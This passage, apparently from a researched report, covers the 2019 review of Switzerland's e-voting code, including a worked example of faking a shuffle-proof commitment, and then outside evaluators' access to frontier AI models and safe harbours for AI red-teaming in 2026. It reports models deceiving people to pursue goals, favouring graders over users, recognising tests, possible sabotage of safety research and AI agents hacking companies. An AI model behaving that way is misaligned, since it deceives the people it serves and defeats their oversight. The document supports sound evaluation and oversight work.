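These terms were still milder than those New South Wales offered that winter, which could require iVote reviewers to stay silent for up to five years. The Swiss terms didn't require anyone to apply to a selection panel, and Scytl said hundreds of people had signed them.

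### Copies outside the official channel

Copies of the code soon appeared elsewhere online. Sarah Jamie Lewis of the Open Privacy Research Society in Canada, who had worked as a security engineer at Amazon and a computer scientist at the British intelligence agency GCHQ, read it. She complained publicly that the code was scattered over hundreds of files. She also said that the programmers had left a comment in one place telling installers to configure the system carefully, instead of preventing the dangerous configuration (Slashdot's *Experts Find Serious Problems With Switzerland's Online Voting System* quoted her remarks to the news site Motherboard).

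Scytl (2019) replied on 22 February that it would answer only comments made through the official channel, because nobody could guarantee that an unofficial copy was genuine. It attributed the criticism mainly to "misunderstandings" of advanced cryptography and said that nobody had found a vulnerability in the protocols. Swiss Post (2019) denied in a blog post that the code had "leaked" and summarised its terms. The denial had some merit, since anyone willing to accept the terms could already get the code.

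By then Lewis was working with Vanessa Teague, who had examined iVote in 2015, and Olivier Pereira, a cryptographer at UCLouvain in Belgium. None of them signed. Lewis told The Daily Swig, in *Until we can get beyond foolish publicity stunts*, that signing would have been "unethical and not in the interest of the public". Open Privacy's *Research into Cryptographic Vulnerabilities* says the unofficial copy let the team publish "without the risk of being silenced".

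Haines, Lewis and colleagues explain in *How not to prove your election outcome* that the researchers nevertheless contacted the Chancellery and Swiss Post and agreed with them on when to go public. The first flaw came out on 12 March. Swiss Post later paid a reward for the findings, although the researchers had ignored its agreement. Open Privacy's share was 2,500 francs. In October Lewis (2019) announced that she was publishing the old code.

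Nobody had doctored the copies, and Swiss Post and Scytl confirmed the flaws. Scytl's worry about fakes was still reasonable in principle, because somebody could have altered the code to make a sound system look broken. The restrictions on sharing kept some of the most capable reviewers out of the official channel, where Swiss Post most wanted them, and the copies spread anyway.

### How to fake a shuffle proof

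An encrypted vote arrives linked to the person who cast it, and the voting system has to break that link before decrypting the vote. In sVote, four servers did this in turn. Each shuffled the votes and re-encrypted them so that nobody could match the votes going in with the votes coming out.

If a clerk carries a box of sealed ballots into a closed room, puts each one in a new envelope and brings them back in a different order, the votes stay secret, but the clerk could have swapped some ballots. A shuffle proof is mathematical evidence that the votes coming out are the ones that went in, and it does not reveal the order.

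To build the proof, a server must fix certain numbers before it has the test it must pass. It does this by publishing a scrambled version of each number, called a commitment, which it can later open to reveal the number. If the server could open the same commitment to a different number, it could change its answer to suit the test.

A small example shows how that can go wrong. The arithmetic is modulo 23, which means keeping only the remainder after dividing by 23. The public numbers are g = 2 and h = 8. To commit to a number m, the server picks a random number r and publishes gᵐ × hʳ.

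1. The server commits to m = 4 with r = 5. The remainder of 2⁴ is 16, and the remainder of 8⁵ is also 16. Multiplied together they make 256, which leaves 3. The server publishes 3.
2. To open the commitment honestly, the server reveals 4 and 5. Anyone can repeat the calculation and get 3.
3. A cheating server knows a secret, x = 3, which links the two public numbers, because 2³ = 8. One factor of 8 is therefore worth three factors of 2. The server can add 3 to m and take 1 from r without changing the result.
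4. It claims that it committed to 7 with r = 4. The remainder of 2⁷ is 13, and the remainder of 8⁴ is 2. Together they make 26, which again leaves 3.

An auditor cannot tell which opening is the original. In the example, anybody can see that 8 is 2³, but sVote did its arithmetic modulo a number more than 600 digits long. Working out x from g and h would have taken far more computing power than anyone had, so the commitments were safe as long as nobody already knew x.

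The server did know it. Each mixing server created its own public numbers by picking a random secret exponent and raising g to that power. That exponent is x. An honest server would forget it straight away, but a dishonest operator could save it, and no check of the finished proof would show the difference. (The real scheme used many numbers like h, each with its own secret, and the trick works the same way.)

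To change votes, a cheat needed control of a server as well as the secret. In one attack, the first server altered votes after learning the random numbers that voters' devices had used to encrypt them, perhaps through malware. Another attack worked from the last server without help from voters' devices, but only if someone had also rigged the election's mathematical settings. IPC's *error in the source code discovered and rectified* (2019), which carried Swiss Post's announcement, correctly stressed that the error did not by itself let anybody into the system, but the purpose of the proof was to catch somebody who was already inside.

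Scytl had published a formal proof that the system was secure. The proof assumed that the shuffle was sound, so it didn't cover how the code generated these numbers. Scytl later said that the system already contained code for generating them properly. The system didn't use that code, and as far as Haines and colleagues knew, none of the official auditors had noticed. Rolf Haenni of the Bern University of Applied Sciences found the same flaw independently. The researchers saw no evidence either way on whether anyone had introduced the flaw deliberately.

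A fairly simple repair is to have the server derive h from a public text, such as the name of the election, using a hash function, which turns data into a kind of fingerprint. Anyone can then repeat the calculation and confirm that nobody computed h from a secret exponent.

### The decryption proof and the voter's codes

After shuffling, each server partly decrypted the votes and had to prove that it had done so correctly. In this kind of proof, the server must respond to a challenge it could not predict. No auditor is present to issue the challenge, so the server is supposed to compute it by hashing all the data the proof covers. sVote left part of the encrypted vote out of the hash, so a cheating server could fix the challenge and response first and then construct an encrypted vote to fit them.

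A server could use this flaw to turn valid votes into nonsense, and Teague later showed that it could be used against iVote too. A cheat would naturally target votes for the other side. He would again need information from voters' devices, and the nonsense votes would look odd to anyone who investigated, but the official check would still pass.

The same mistake undermined the check that voters carried out themselves. Each voter received a sheet by post with a secret code for every possible answer. After she voted, the website showed the codes for the answers it had received, and she compared them with her sheet. Malware on her computer could submit a meaningless vote and still get the right codes back. She would then believe that her vote had been received correctly, but the count would later reject it.

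On 12 March the Chancellery had told the public that the first flaw did not affect the older system, which four cantons used. This flaw did. Swiss Post's *Ballot box not hacked, errors in the source code* (2019) ruled out manipulation of past votes, because an attack would have left invalid votes that officials would have seen when they decrypted the ballot box. That is a good argument that nobody had used this particular attack.

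Haines and colleagues found other weaknesses. For instance, a voter's device had to prove that her codes were right when multiplied together, but not that each one was right. They were unsure whether an attacker could exploit that in practice, and they had inspected only a small fraction of the code.

### Why 3,200 hackers missed the flaws

While the researchers were reading the code, Swiss Post also invited the public to attack the system in an intrusion test that ran from 25 February to 24 March 2019. The test drew around 3,200 people from 137 countries, and none of them got into the ballot box.

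| | Intrusion test | Code review, to 29 March 2019 |
|---|---|---|
| Task | Break into the running system | Read the code and documents |
| Reports submitted | 173 | 84 |
| Reports accepted | 16 | 28 |
| Critical flaws | 0 | 3 |

The two results are consistent. The hackers had four weeks to break in from outside. The three critical flaws concerned what a dishonest operator, a successful intruder or malware on a voter's computer could do to the proofs. Hackers could have kept attacking the servers for years without finding the faulty mathematics. If Swiss Post had run only the intrusion test, it could have truthfully announced that thousands of experts had failed to break in, and cantons would probably have kept using the system.

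In New South Wales in 2015, by contrast, the flaw was in the live website, not in the vote-counting code. An authority that relies on only one kind of examination risks missing flaws that the other would have found.

On 29 March Swiss Post withdrew its system from the national vote in May, and the Chancellery announced a review of how it licensed and certified e-voting. In June the Federal Council shelved a plan to make online voting a regular option. By mid-year Swiss Post had abandoned the system, and the canton of Geneva had withdrawn the only alternative.

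sVote 2.1 had never counted a real vote when its flaws were found. Four cantons had used the older system, with its faulty voter check, for three years before anyone outside found the problem. Other authorities might still conclude that publishing code is a mistake, because the episode was expensive and embarrassing for Swiss Post.

### The 2022 rules

The Chancellery spent much of 2020 consulting Swiss and foreign experts in computing, cryptography and political science about what to do next. That spring Swiss Post bought the rights it needed to develop the code without Scytl. A public consultation followed in 2021, and a new ordinance took effect on 1 July 2022.

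Its Article 12 reads almost like a response to the 2019 agreement, requiring that the code be available through "a simple process that is free of charge and does not require registration". Researchers "may publish reports and findings relating to flaws" (Federal Chancellery, 2022).

| | 2019 agreement | 2022 ordinance |
|---|---|---|
| Getting the code | Individuals only, after registering | Anyone, without registering |
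| Working with others | No sharing of code | Free to discuss it and quote from it |
| Publishing a flaw | At least 45 days after the last message | Allowed, though the owner may ask for a delay |
| Breaking the terms | Loss of access, possible legal action | Legal action only over commercial or productive use |

The rule on legal action probably matters most. The owner of the code may still ask researchers to report flaws at once and to wait before publishing. But if a researcher publishes early, the owner cannot sue her or seek her prosecution for it unless she has also put the code to "commercial or productive use". The owner must mention this limit in its terms, so researchers do not have to find it in the ordinance.

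Cantons must also ensure that the public can see the software documentation, instructions for running the system on one's own computers, and evidence that the working programs came from the published code (Federal Chancellery, 2022). California's reviewers lacked that evidence in 2007. In its explanatory report, the Chancellery suggests publishing about six months before the system goes into use. Officials can withhold some material, for example to protect personal data, but they must first consider redacting or summarising it.

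The government also changed who appoints the examiners. Under the old rules, a canton or the system's operator commissioned the certification, much as American vendors hire their own testing laboratories. The Chancellery admitted that disclosure had exposed serious flaws "that had not been detected by the previous evaluations and certifications". It now commissions most examinations itself and publishes the reports, along with a response from the examined organisation if it wants one published. The Chancellery expected the first stage of the new trials to cost the national government about 1.25 million francs.

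The new rules also limit the size of the trials. At most 30% of a canton's voters and 10% of the national electorate may vote online, not counting Swiss citizens abroad and people whose disabilities prevent them from voting unaided in secret. Every system must now offer complete verifiability, however few people use it.

### What the new examiners found

The Chancellery's first examiners started work in the summer of 2021. They included Haines, Pereira and Teague, who had helped break the old system and now had a government contract to review the cryptographic design of its successor. They pointed out that the specification did not explain how the parts of the system checked one another's identity. When Swiss Post looked into this, it found a way to attack the voter's codes, well before anyone voted with the new system.

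Haenni and three colleagues from Bern reviewed the software and expressed both praise and frustration in *Examination of the Swiss Post Internet Voting System* (Haenni, Koenig and colleagues, 2022). They felt they were looking at an "unfinished project". The software's core had nearly 175,000 lines of code. Swiss Post kept releasing new versions, so the reviewers had to reread parts of it until the Chancellery told everyone to stick to one version.

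The reviewers found no obvious programming errors that an attacker could exploit directly, but they considered two of the software's assumptions unacceptable. The software assumed that a voter would never submit several ballots at the same moment, which an attacker might do deliberately. It also relied on each machine's operating system to supply good random numbers, and encryption is only as strong as those numbers. They declined to predict whether the system would ever meet the legal requirements, but they praised Swiss Post's developers for answering questions quickly and wanting to learn from the review.

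In April 2022 the Chancellery announced that the system had improved significantly but still needed substantial work. The first new trial took place 14 months later. New South Wales, by contrast, had gone ahead with iVote in 2019 after a similar warning.

Appointing the examiners was only one of several changes that may have contributed to the improvement. Swiss Post had also replaced its supplier with an in-house team, the security requirements were more precise, and the examiners knew what had gone wrong in 2019.

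### Rewards for finding flaws

Cantons must now make sure that people who submit useful reports of security flaws receive a reward. Article 13 (Federal Chancellery, 2022) also requires a designated body to assess each report and publish its answer. The programme combines a permanent invitation to look for errors in the code and documents with a public test of the online system.

Swiss Post promises in its *FAQ* that researchers can publish their findings. For serious findings, it asks for up to 90 days to investigate, twice the minimum wait of 2019, but it cannot keep extending this period by sending emails.

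About 3,400 people joined the intrusion test in 2022, and none broke into the ballot box. In 2024 one participant earned 1,500 francs for a minor flaw in the voting server, plus a 3,000-franc bonus for the first confirmed finding, according to Swiss Post's *Final report on the e-voting public intrusion test* (2024).

The July 2026 test attracted more than twice as many people as the previous year's. Participants attacked a copy of the system and did not reach the votes, Inside IT's *Hacker finden keine Lücke im E-Voting der Post* (2026) reported. They found six flaws and earned 38,000 francs, according to Netzwoche's *Ethische Hacker finden 6 Bugs im E-Voting-System der Post* (2026). None was critical, but one was high-risk (Swissinfo's *Swiss Post reports e-voting system has no major vulnerabilities* (2026)). These are good results, but people still need to read the code, because the 2019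 test looked even better while the system's cryptographic proofs were broken.

### Back in use, and the votes Basel could not open

Online voting returned on 18 June 2023 in Basel-Stadt, St Gallen and Thurgau. Graubünden followed in March 2024, according to the Federal Chancellery's *Media releases*. By autumn 2026 the Chancellery listed six cantons, including Lucerne and Neuchâtel. Netzwoche's *Genf steht vor E-Voting-Comeback* (2026) reported that Geneva, which once ran its own system, plans to start using Swiss Post's in June 2027.

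The worst failure since the restart came on 8 March 2026, when officials in Basel-Stadt could not decrypt 2,048 electronic votes in a national referendum. Most of the people entitled to vote online there were Swiss citizens living abroad, and 30 were voters with disabilities. All the keys to the electronic ballot box had failed, according to Swissinfo (2026). They were stored on USB sticks, and the IT experts whom the canton called in could not make them work. No one has shown that the failure involved fake proofs.

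The lost votes made up less than 4% of those cast in the canton and would not have changed any result. Slashdot's *Swiss E-Voting Pilot Can't Count 2,048 Ballots* reported that Basel-Stadt suspended its trial until the end of December and that prosecutors opened criminal proceedings. The canton also ordered an outside investigation. Three days after the vote, the Chancellery said it had no concrete reason to question further trials elsewhere. In April it let St Gallen, Graubünden and Thurgau continue after they reviewed their procedures, and said a repeat was very unlikely.

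Reversemode's *A Swiss E-Voting Mystery* (2026), a post on an independent security blog, questioned the official account. It asked what exactly the three USB sticks had contained and why they had all failed, and raised the possibility of sabotage. The Federal Chancellery says it had hired a security firm, Orange Cyberdefense Switzerland, to assess whether Basel-Stadt and three other cantons complied with the ordinance. Publishing the source code helps outsiders work out whether somebody could alter votes unnoticed, but it helps them much less in judging whether a canton's staff will be able to open the ballot box on the day.

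Critics also have older objections to the design. The voter's codes protect her only if the people who generate and print the sheets are honest, because anyone who knows all the codes can show her whichever one she expects. Auditors have to trust that at least one of four separate control components is working properly, but cryptographers usually want a proof that holds even if every server is compromised.

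The separation between those components matters more if one organisation runs most of them, and Swiss Post has hosted the online ones itself. From 2028 the telecoms company Swisscom will run part of the system, according to Inside IT's *E-Voting* (2026). In *Die Post lagert Teile von eVoting an Swisscom aus*, Fichter (2026) criticised Swiss Post for outsourcing part of a prestige project when it was already moving core services to American data centres. Outsourcing to Swisscom could still make the voting system safer if Swisscom takes over some of the control components, because a dishonest insider at Swiss Post could no longer reach all the online ones.

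## Who can examine frontier models in 2026, and how deeply?

The public can download the source code of Switzerland's voting system, but not the best models from OpenAI, Anthropic or Google. Outsiders mostly learn about those models from what the developer agrees to show them, which has often meant a few days of testing shortly before release. In September 2026 the heads of OpenAI and Anthropic promised evaluators the kind of access their own employees have. By early December, one of the first evaluators to take up OpenAI's offer was complaining publicly about how little it could see.

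### How deep is deep enough?

Toby Shevlane, an AI governance researcher, proposed structured access in 2022 as a compromise between publishing a model for anyone to download and keeping it private. It would let the developer block dangerous uses without shutting everybody out.

Controls designed to restrict users also restrict auditors. In 2024 Stephen Casper and his co-authors argued that black-box access was not enough for a rigorous audit, and that developers could safely grant more access by combining technical controls with contracts and secure premises.

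Casper also worked on the January 2026 paper in which Charnock and colleagues tried to make this argument specific enough for regulators to use. Under the EU's code of practice, developers should give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, which may mean best practice, the state of the art or "other more innovative processes". The code doesn't specify what any of these involves. Charnock and colleagues proposed an access level for each.

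| Level | Term in the EU code | Access to the model | Information about it | When it might suit |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AL1 | Best practice | Black-box | Minimal | A minor update, or a new model that poses little systemic risk |
| AL2 | State of the art | Grey-box | Substantial | A significant jump in capabilities |
| AL3 | More innovative | White-box | Comprehensive | A step change in capabilities, or a release decision that depends on the results |

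On this reading, a developer could give evaluators the lowest of the three levels and still claim to follow best practice. The mapping is the researchers' own interpretation of the code, and they expect the standards to change.

### What most outsiders can see

Ordinary users and most independent researchers can test only the product on sale, with its refusals and filters in place. Usage limits may stop researchers from running enough tests to get a statistically meaningful result. They also have to wait until the model is released, when any harm may already have started. OpenAI and Anthropic have both run programmes that give researchers free credit, which makes the research cheaper, but these researchers still see roughly what a paying customer sees.

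Government institutes and a few private evaluators get access before release. OpenAI has supported outside tests of unfinished models since GPT-4, and says it lets independent laboratories use their own methods. It told the Future of Life Institute (2025), a nonprofit that surveys AI companies about safety, that it had worked with the US and UK government institutes and with the private groups METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs. Assessors received early checkpoints of its o3 model as well as the versions it was considering for launch.

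Even a government institute depends on the developer's cooperation. At the UK AI Security Institute, Souly, Kirk and colleagues (2026) tested whether four models would sabotage safety research while working as assistants in a simulated AI laboratory. The researchers could read the three Anthropic models' full chain of thought, the text a model writes while working through a problem, but not that of OpenAI's GPT-5, so if GPT-5 behaved well, they had less evidence about why.

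The UK institute also could not verify the final safeguards that users received with GPT-5.5, a later OpenAI model. Similarly, New South Wales hired Demtech to review iVote but gave the firm unfinished code.

Private evaluators can have just as little time. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* describes tests of whether models secretly work against the people they are supposed to serve. Apollo had three days with a near-final version of OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra, and could see its reasoning on two of those days.

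METR got considerably deeper access for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)*. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI each gave it access to their most capable internal models, including the raw chains of thought, and to unpublished information. METR was studying the risks from AI agents that the companies use in-house, so it would have learned much less from testing only released models. But it covered four companies in a month, and did not work as staff at any of them.

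### The promises of September 2026

Over the summer of 2026, OpenAI's AI agents hacked into several companies. The attack on Hugging Face, a site where people share AI models, caused particular alarm. After the details came out, Anthropic said it would host embedded evaluators, outsiders who would work inside the company with employee-level access. On 12 September, OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, then promised "employee-like access", according to NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026). Elon Musk, Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind and Satya Nadella of Microsoft also publicly backed embedding outside evaluators.

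OpenAI made further commitments under an agreement called the White House Accord, which it later cited when it announced its first embedded evaluators.

Evaluators quickly set out what they thought such promises should mean. The AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), an open letter of 18 September, asked for at least five things:

1. Evaluators should be independent and have full editorial control. AI developers should not own or govern them, do other significant business with them, or make any payment depend on what they find.
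2. Each developer should bring in several organisations with different expertise, and let them say publicly where they disagree.
3. Evaluators should be open about their methods, findings and terms of access, and able to speak directly to the company's board.
4. Companies should not retaliate against evaluators for unflattering conclusions, whether by suing them or by cutting off their funding.
5. Evaluators should have the same access as senior employees who do comparable risk assessments, except where that would expose sensitive data about customers or other third parties.

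More than 100 people signed as individuals, including the AI pioneer Geoffrey Hinton and several staff of METR and Transluce, a nonprofit research laboratory.

The American voting laboratories of 2004 would have failed the third condition because their contracts with vendors kept their work secret. They might have complied with the ban on payments tied to findings, since it allows a company to pay its examiner a fixed fee. The fourth condition also requires funding that continues even when the findings are unwelcome, which laboratories that depended on vendors' fees could not count on.

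Three days later, GovAI, a research institute that studies AI policy, published *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI*, with Charnock as lead author and Casper as a co-author. The paper recommended continuous assessments, with a detailed public report at least every three months. The assessments would cover how a company monitors the AI agents it uses internally, what it permits those agents to do, and whether its models follow their developers' intentions.

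OpenAI then published its own list. On 22 September, Constantin (2026) reported in *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* that it named four areas for assessors to examine and seven principles for them to follow. Evaluators benefit from knowing what a developer thinks needs checking, but a company may miss its own blind spots, so evaluators also need room to choose other questions.

### October: dismissals at OpenAI, and METR at Anthropic

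Around the start of October, OpenAI fired three employees who had worked on safety, Mikita Balesni, Tomek Korbak and Jasmine Wang. They said the company was punishing them for speaking out about safety or working with outside researchers, and they feared it would retreat from a recent safety commitment. OpenAI said it had fired them for mishandling sensitive information and had not abandoned the commitment, according to NPR's *Fired OpenAI employees question the company's commitment to safety* (2026).

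The public evidence doesn't establish why OpenAI dismissed them. The dispute is still relevant to outside access because Korbak had been the technical contact for two evaluators investigating the Hugging Face attack. Evaluators need employees to explain things to them, and employees may be less forthcoming if they think they could be fired for it.

Anthropic made an arrangement with METR that October. In November METR published a report on Anthropic's use of AI to speed up the development of new models. According to NPR, the report raised concerns about how close leading companies were to having AI build more powerful AI on its own, and some people called for new regulation.

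### What OpenAI opened in November

On 16 November OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* announced four partners.

Apollo Research is looking for signs that models try to subvert the methods their developers use to align or control them. It asks whether training encourages this, whether tests can provoke it, whether it happens when OpenAI's staff use the models, and whether anyone could detect it from the models' reasoning.

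METR is looking for misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run, a stage of training that rewards a model for successful attempts at a task. Transluce is checking whether OpenAI's own tests detect behaviour such as deception and manipulation. Goodfire, a company that specialises in interpretability (the study of what happens inside a model), will help OpenAI monitor and debug its training.

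| Evaluator | Staff and time | Models and records opened | Approval and payment |
|---|---|---|---|
| Apollo Research | Six people for four months | Selected public and unreleased models, checkpoints, training data, test results and monitoring records | OpenAI pre-approves employees for Apollo to talk to |
| METR | First of two planned assessments | Checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records from one training run | METR sets its own priorities within the agreed access |
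| Transluce | Six weeks from early December | A few models, including at least one internal one, with raw reasoning; selected tests, many transcripts and safety documents | OpenAI approves staff and requests for more access. It pays Transluce no fee but covers computing costs |
| Goodfire | A team of interpretability researchers | Model internals | OpenAI's own researchers are the main audience |

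The most detailed terms are in Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI*. Transluce's staff work at OpenAI's offices on OpenAI's devices and may run some of their own tests. OpenAI can vet them for security, confidentiality and conflicts of interest. Transluce has to ask to see anything else, and OpenAI decides. Transluce can appeal to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, a committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. It can also tell the public what it asked for, what OpenAI refused, and how that affected its conclusions.

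This is a real improvement on a few days of prompts. Six weeks is longer than the 20 business days in the EU code, even if they include Christmas and New Year. Transluce will also be able to compare OpenAI's tests with records of what the models actually did. But it said its access was "not comparable" to "employee-level" or "employee-like" access. OpenAI and Transluce plan to follow the pilot with a fuller assessment in early 2027 but have not agreed on the details.

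### Did OpenAI keep its promise?

Sydney Von Arx, who founded the AI safety group Nightingale, told NPR that the evaluators had very narrow access and that only two of the four seemed able to talk to employees. If an employee not on the approved list contacts Apollo's team, the team must involve OpenAI before any substantive conversation. Von Arx thought such conversations mattered because employees "tell you what you're missing." No evaluator could read OpenAI's internal Slack messages. Korbak called Altman's September promise an "awkward overpromise" that the company wanted to drop quietly.

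Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, was pleased that OpenAI had voluntarily let in credible groups. He found it plausible that the pilots met OpenAI's commitments under the White House Accord. He also noted that OpenAI's announcement mentioned the accord but not Altman's stronger promise.

OpenAI replied that embedded evaluation had no standards yet and that the company expected to deepen the relationships over time. It said evaluators could ask to speak to employees not on the approved list. Lama Ahmad, who leads this work at OpenAI, said the company was giving deep access to some of its most sensitive tools and models, and had chosen those that mattered most for assessing its safety claims.

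Starting small is reasonable, since each outsider with deep access creates a security risk and takes up staff time. The argument about missing standards is weaker. Transluce plans to document its conditions using AEF-1, an existing standard for outside evaluations, and the Forum had published its conditions two months before the pilots. Neither covers every practical question about working inside a company, but the Forum's letter does describe what employee-level access would require. OpenAI's pilots meet the Forum's condition about using several evaluators but fall short of its condition about access.

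The disagreement got worse in December. Faisal (2026) reported in *OpenAI Accused of Shrinking Its Independent Safety Audit* that Alex Meinke, Apollo's head of research, said OpenAI had interpreted the whole assessment as covering "one part of one model's training". Mark Chen, OpenAI's head of research, called this a "mischaracterization of the initial access" and said he was disappointed that Apollo had tried to influence the decision while talks were continuing. Nightingale sided with Apollo and wrote that the access was too limited to assess the claims in question.

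EconoTimes' *Apollo Says OpenAI Limited Access During AI Safety Pilot* (2026) reports that Apollo had already said the original terms fell short of its standard for a credible embedded evaluation. Apollo went ahead anyway, perhaps hoping to see enough to be useful. Outsiders can't easily judge who is right about the scope, because OpenAI had promised "selected" models and "relevant" training data, and both sides could argue at length over who selects and what is relevant.

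### Does the depth of access decide which flaws people find?

In the voting disputes, what examiners found often depended on the kind of access they had. In Switzerland, hackers could not break into the electronic ballot box, but people who read the code found that the proofs meant to show an honest count were broken.

The AI evidence points the same way. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing a finished model could not have caught the problem behind the Hugging Face attack, because the problem arose much earlier in development. Some of the worst risks could also arise while a company is using a model internally. Others depend on how the company responds when a model does something worrying, which nobody can learn by questioning the model. Apollo sells evaluations and would benefit from deeper access, but the point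 about timing is hard to dispute, since an evaluator who arrives in the last week can't observe what happened months before.

Some flaws also show up only when evaluators can compare versions of a model. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes earlier work with OpenAI on models at different stages of reinforcement learning. As training went on, the models could increasingly favour what they thought a grader wanted over what the user had asked for. Someone who tested only the final model might notice this preference but could not see that it had grown during training.

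Models also sometimes recognise that they are being tested, which made Apollo Research less confident in a good result for one of Google's Gemini models. Election officials guard against the same problem by testing some voting machines during the election itself. The closest equivalent for a model is reading records of its ordinary work inside the company, which requires much deeper access.

But evaluators can find important things without seeing inside a model. In 2024 Apollo gave six frontier models a goal and set up situations in which they could pursue it by deceiving people. Several did so when the instructions strongly pushed them towards the goal. The researchers could see this from what the models wrote and did, without access to the weights. Charnock and colleagues agree that black-box testing can reveal dangerous abilities and ways around safeguards before release, especially if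 the developer supplies a version that does not refuse requests. Two outsiders also found the most serious flaw in New South Wales's iVote system by examining the public website.

Deep access does not guarantee a good examination either. The laboratories that used to test American voting machines read vendors' source code but checked it only against a standard, and they passed insecure machines. An AI evaluator who is allowed to open every file but must answer a narrow question could also miss serious flaws.

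Time and staff matter too. If all six of Apollo's people work full-time for four months, they will put in about 100 person-weeks, compared with about twelve for the Georgia voting-machine study. But if Meinke is right about the scope, they will spend that time on a small part of what they came to examine. The lesson from voting holds for AI if depth includes the stage of development, the records and the people an evaluator can reach. A simple ranking from black-box to white-box leaves much of that out. Transluce, for example, may learn more from a large collection of transcripts than from a few hours with a model's weights.

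### Can the public trust examiners whom the developer picked?

American critics distrusted certificates from testers whom the voting vendors had chosen and paid, and the Swiss government now appoints most examiners itself.

OpenAI has even more control over its pilots than those vendors had over their tests. It chose the four organisations, can reject individual members of Transluce's team, and decides on requests for more access. A voting vendor, by contrast, had to show its source code to the laboratory it hired. Transluce takes no fee, but the promise of a fuller assessment in 2027 gives it a reason to stay on good terms with OpenAI. If the evaluators report no serious problems, readers will have to ask whether OpenAI steered them away from the places where problems were likely, though none of this suggests that the evaluators will hide anything.

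Mowshowitz thought Goodfire's role looked a lot like contract work, and cited a report in The Information that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire reportedly turned the idea down because it thought it could be more valuable on its own. Its refusal is some evidence of independence, and its findings may well make OpenAI's models safer. But its main job is to help OpenAI's researchers, so a favorable report from Goodfire would reassure the public less than one from Transluce.

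Some evidence suggests that examiners chosen by developers can also be tough. Anthropic let METR review the part of its February 2026 risk report about AI automating research. According to METR's *Updated Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section* (2026), METR saw five passages that Anthropic had removed from the public version, a draft of an internal review, and answers to more than two dozen questions. METR (2026) then published both its original review and an updated one, and said it expected Anthropic to change the public report accordingly. The review seems to have had some influence on the company. METR's November report on Anthropic was not good publicity for the company either, and Apollo criticised OpenAI in public within weeks of starting its pilot.

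These cases make it less likely that the evaluators are telling their hosts what they want to hear. An organisation that has published unwelcome findings before deserves more trust when it finds nothing wrong. But the cases can't show what a company withheld from the evaluators, and they may be unrepresentative, since a developer that expected a damaging report could choose not to invite anyone.

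A public examiner solves only part of the problem. No developer chose the UK institute, yet its researchers could not read GPT-5's reasoning. A government institute may be independent of the developer and still see only what the developer chooses to show it, unless it has something like the California secretary of state's power to withdraw approval.

Uninvited researchers still have to use ordinary accounts. The AI Evaluator Forum asked companies to widen access for these researchers too, and said embedded evaluators should not replace them.

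## What should a safe harbour for AI researchers protect them from?

A developer that promises not to sue uninvited researchers can still close their accounts. Researchers also depend on people inside the companies. After OpenAI dismissed three safety researchers in autumn 2026, members of Congress asked the company to protect employees who share safety information.

### Five ways to stop a researcher

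| What can happen | What would protect the researcher | Who can provide it |
|---|---|---|
| The company sues | A promise not to sue, or a law against such suits | The company or a legislature |
| Prosecutors bring charges | A prosecution policy or a change in criminal law | The government or a legislature |
| The company closes the account | A promise to keep it open, with an independent appeal | The company, or a law that compels it |
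| The company refuses access next time | An outside body that decides who gets in | The company, or a law that compels it |
| The company dismisses an employee who helped | Written permission to share information, or employment law | The company or a legislature |

A company can't promise that prosecutors will leave a researcher alone, but they have a weak case under the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) if the company authorised the research in advance. Authorisation doesn't help if the output itself is illegal. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) warns that asking a model for certain images can be a crime in some places, even if the person asking only wants to test its safeguards.

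### The 2024 proposal

Their paper, which 23 researchers signed, compared the policies of OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Meta, Cohere, Inflection and Midjourney. The companies' terms generally banned the tests that safety researchers wanted to run, such as getting around a model's safeguards. As far as the researchers knew, OpenAI, Anthropic, Inflection and Midjourney had suspended accounts over public-interest research.

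Midjourney, which makes an image generator, did this most often. It repeatedly suspended the artist Reid Southen, one of the paper's co-authors, after he reported that its images had a "visual plagiarism problem". Midjourney gave no refunds and banned credit cards and email addresses, which made it hard for suspended users to open new accounts.

The evidence has gaps. Longpre and colleagues withheld the details of most suspensions to protect the people involved, so readers cannot judge whether each company had a good reason. They learned about researchers' fears from informal conversations among themselves and with colleagues, all of whom had gone ahead with safety research. This leaves out people who were too worried to start, so the problem could be larger than it looks.

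The paper proposed two commitments. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would promise not to sue good-faith researchers under the CFAA or Section 1201, the ban on bypassing digital locks. It would waive any terms of use that forbade the research. If someone else sued a researcher, the company would make it known that the researcher had acted in good faith.

Under the technical safe harbour, a company would make "all reasonable efforts" not to penalise accounts used for good-faith research. It would not restrict a project because the results might hurt its business. Independent reviewers would consider applications for access. Researchers could appeal against a suspension, and the company would restore any account it had closed wrongly.

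In return, researchers would have to report flaws promptly, keep dangerous details private for an agreed period (usually 90 days) and avoid disrupting the service. Anyone who came across another person's data would have to stop, report it and delete all copies.

In March 2024, more than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter calling for a safe harbour. That June, *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre, 2024) reported that some companies supported the idea but their lawyers were cautious. Several companies had indicated that they would not change their policies until the government made them.

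### What the companies changed

OpenAI extended its safe harbour to some research on model safety after reading an early draft of the 2024 paper. After the paper came out, Anthropic began paying people who found "universal jailbreaks", techniques that defeat a model's safeguards across many different requests. *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (Klyman, Longpre and colleagues, 2025) recorded these changes but still found no major developer that offered comprehensive protection. Cohere allowed attacks on its systems without making an explicit legal promise. Meta kept the right to decide, at its "final and sole discretion", whether a researcher had acted in good faith.

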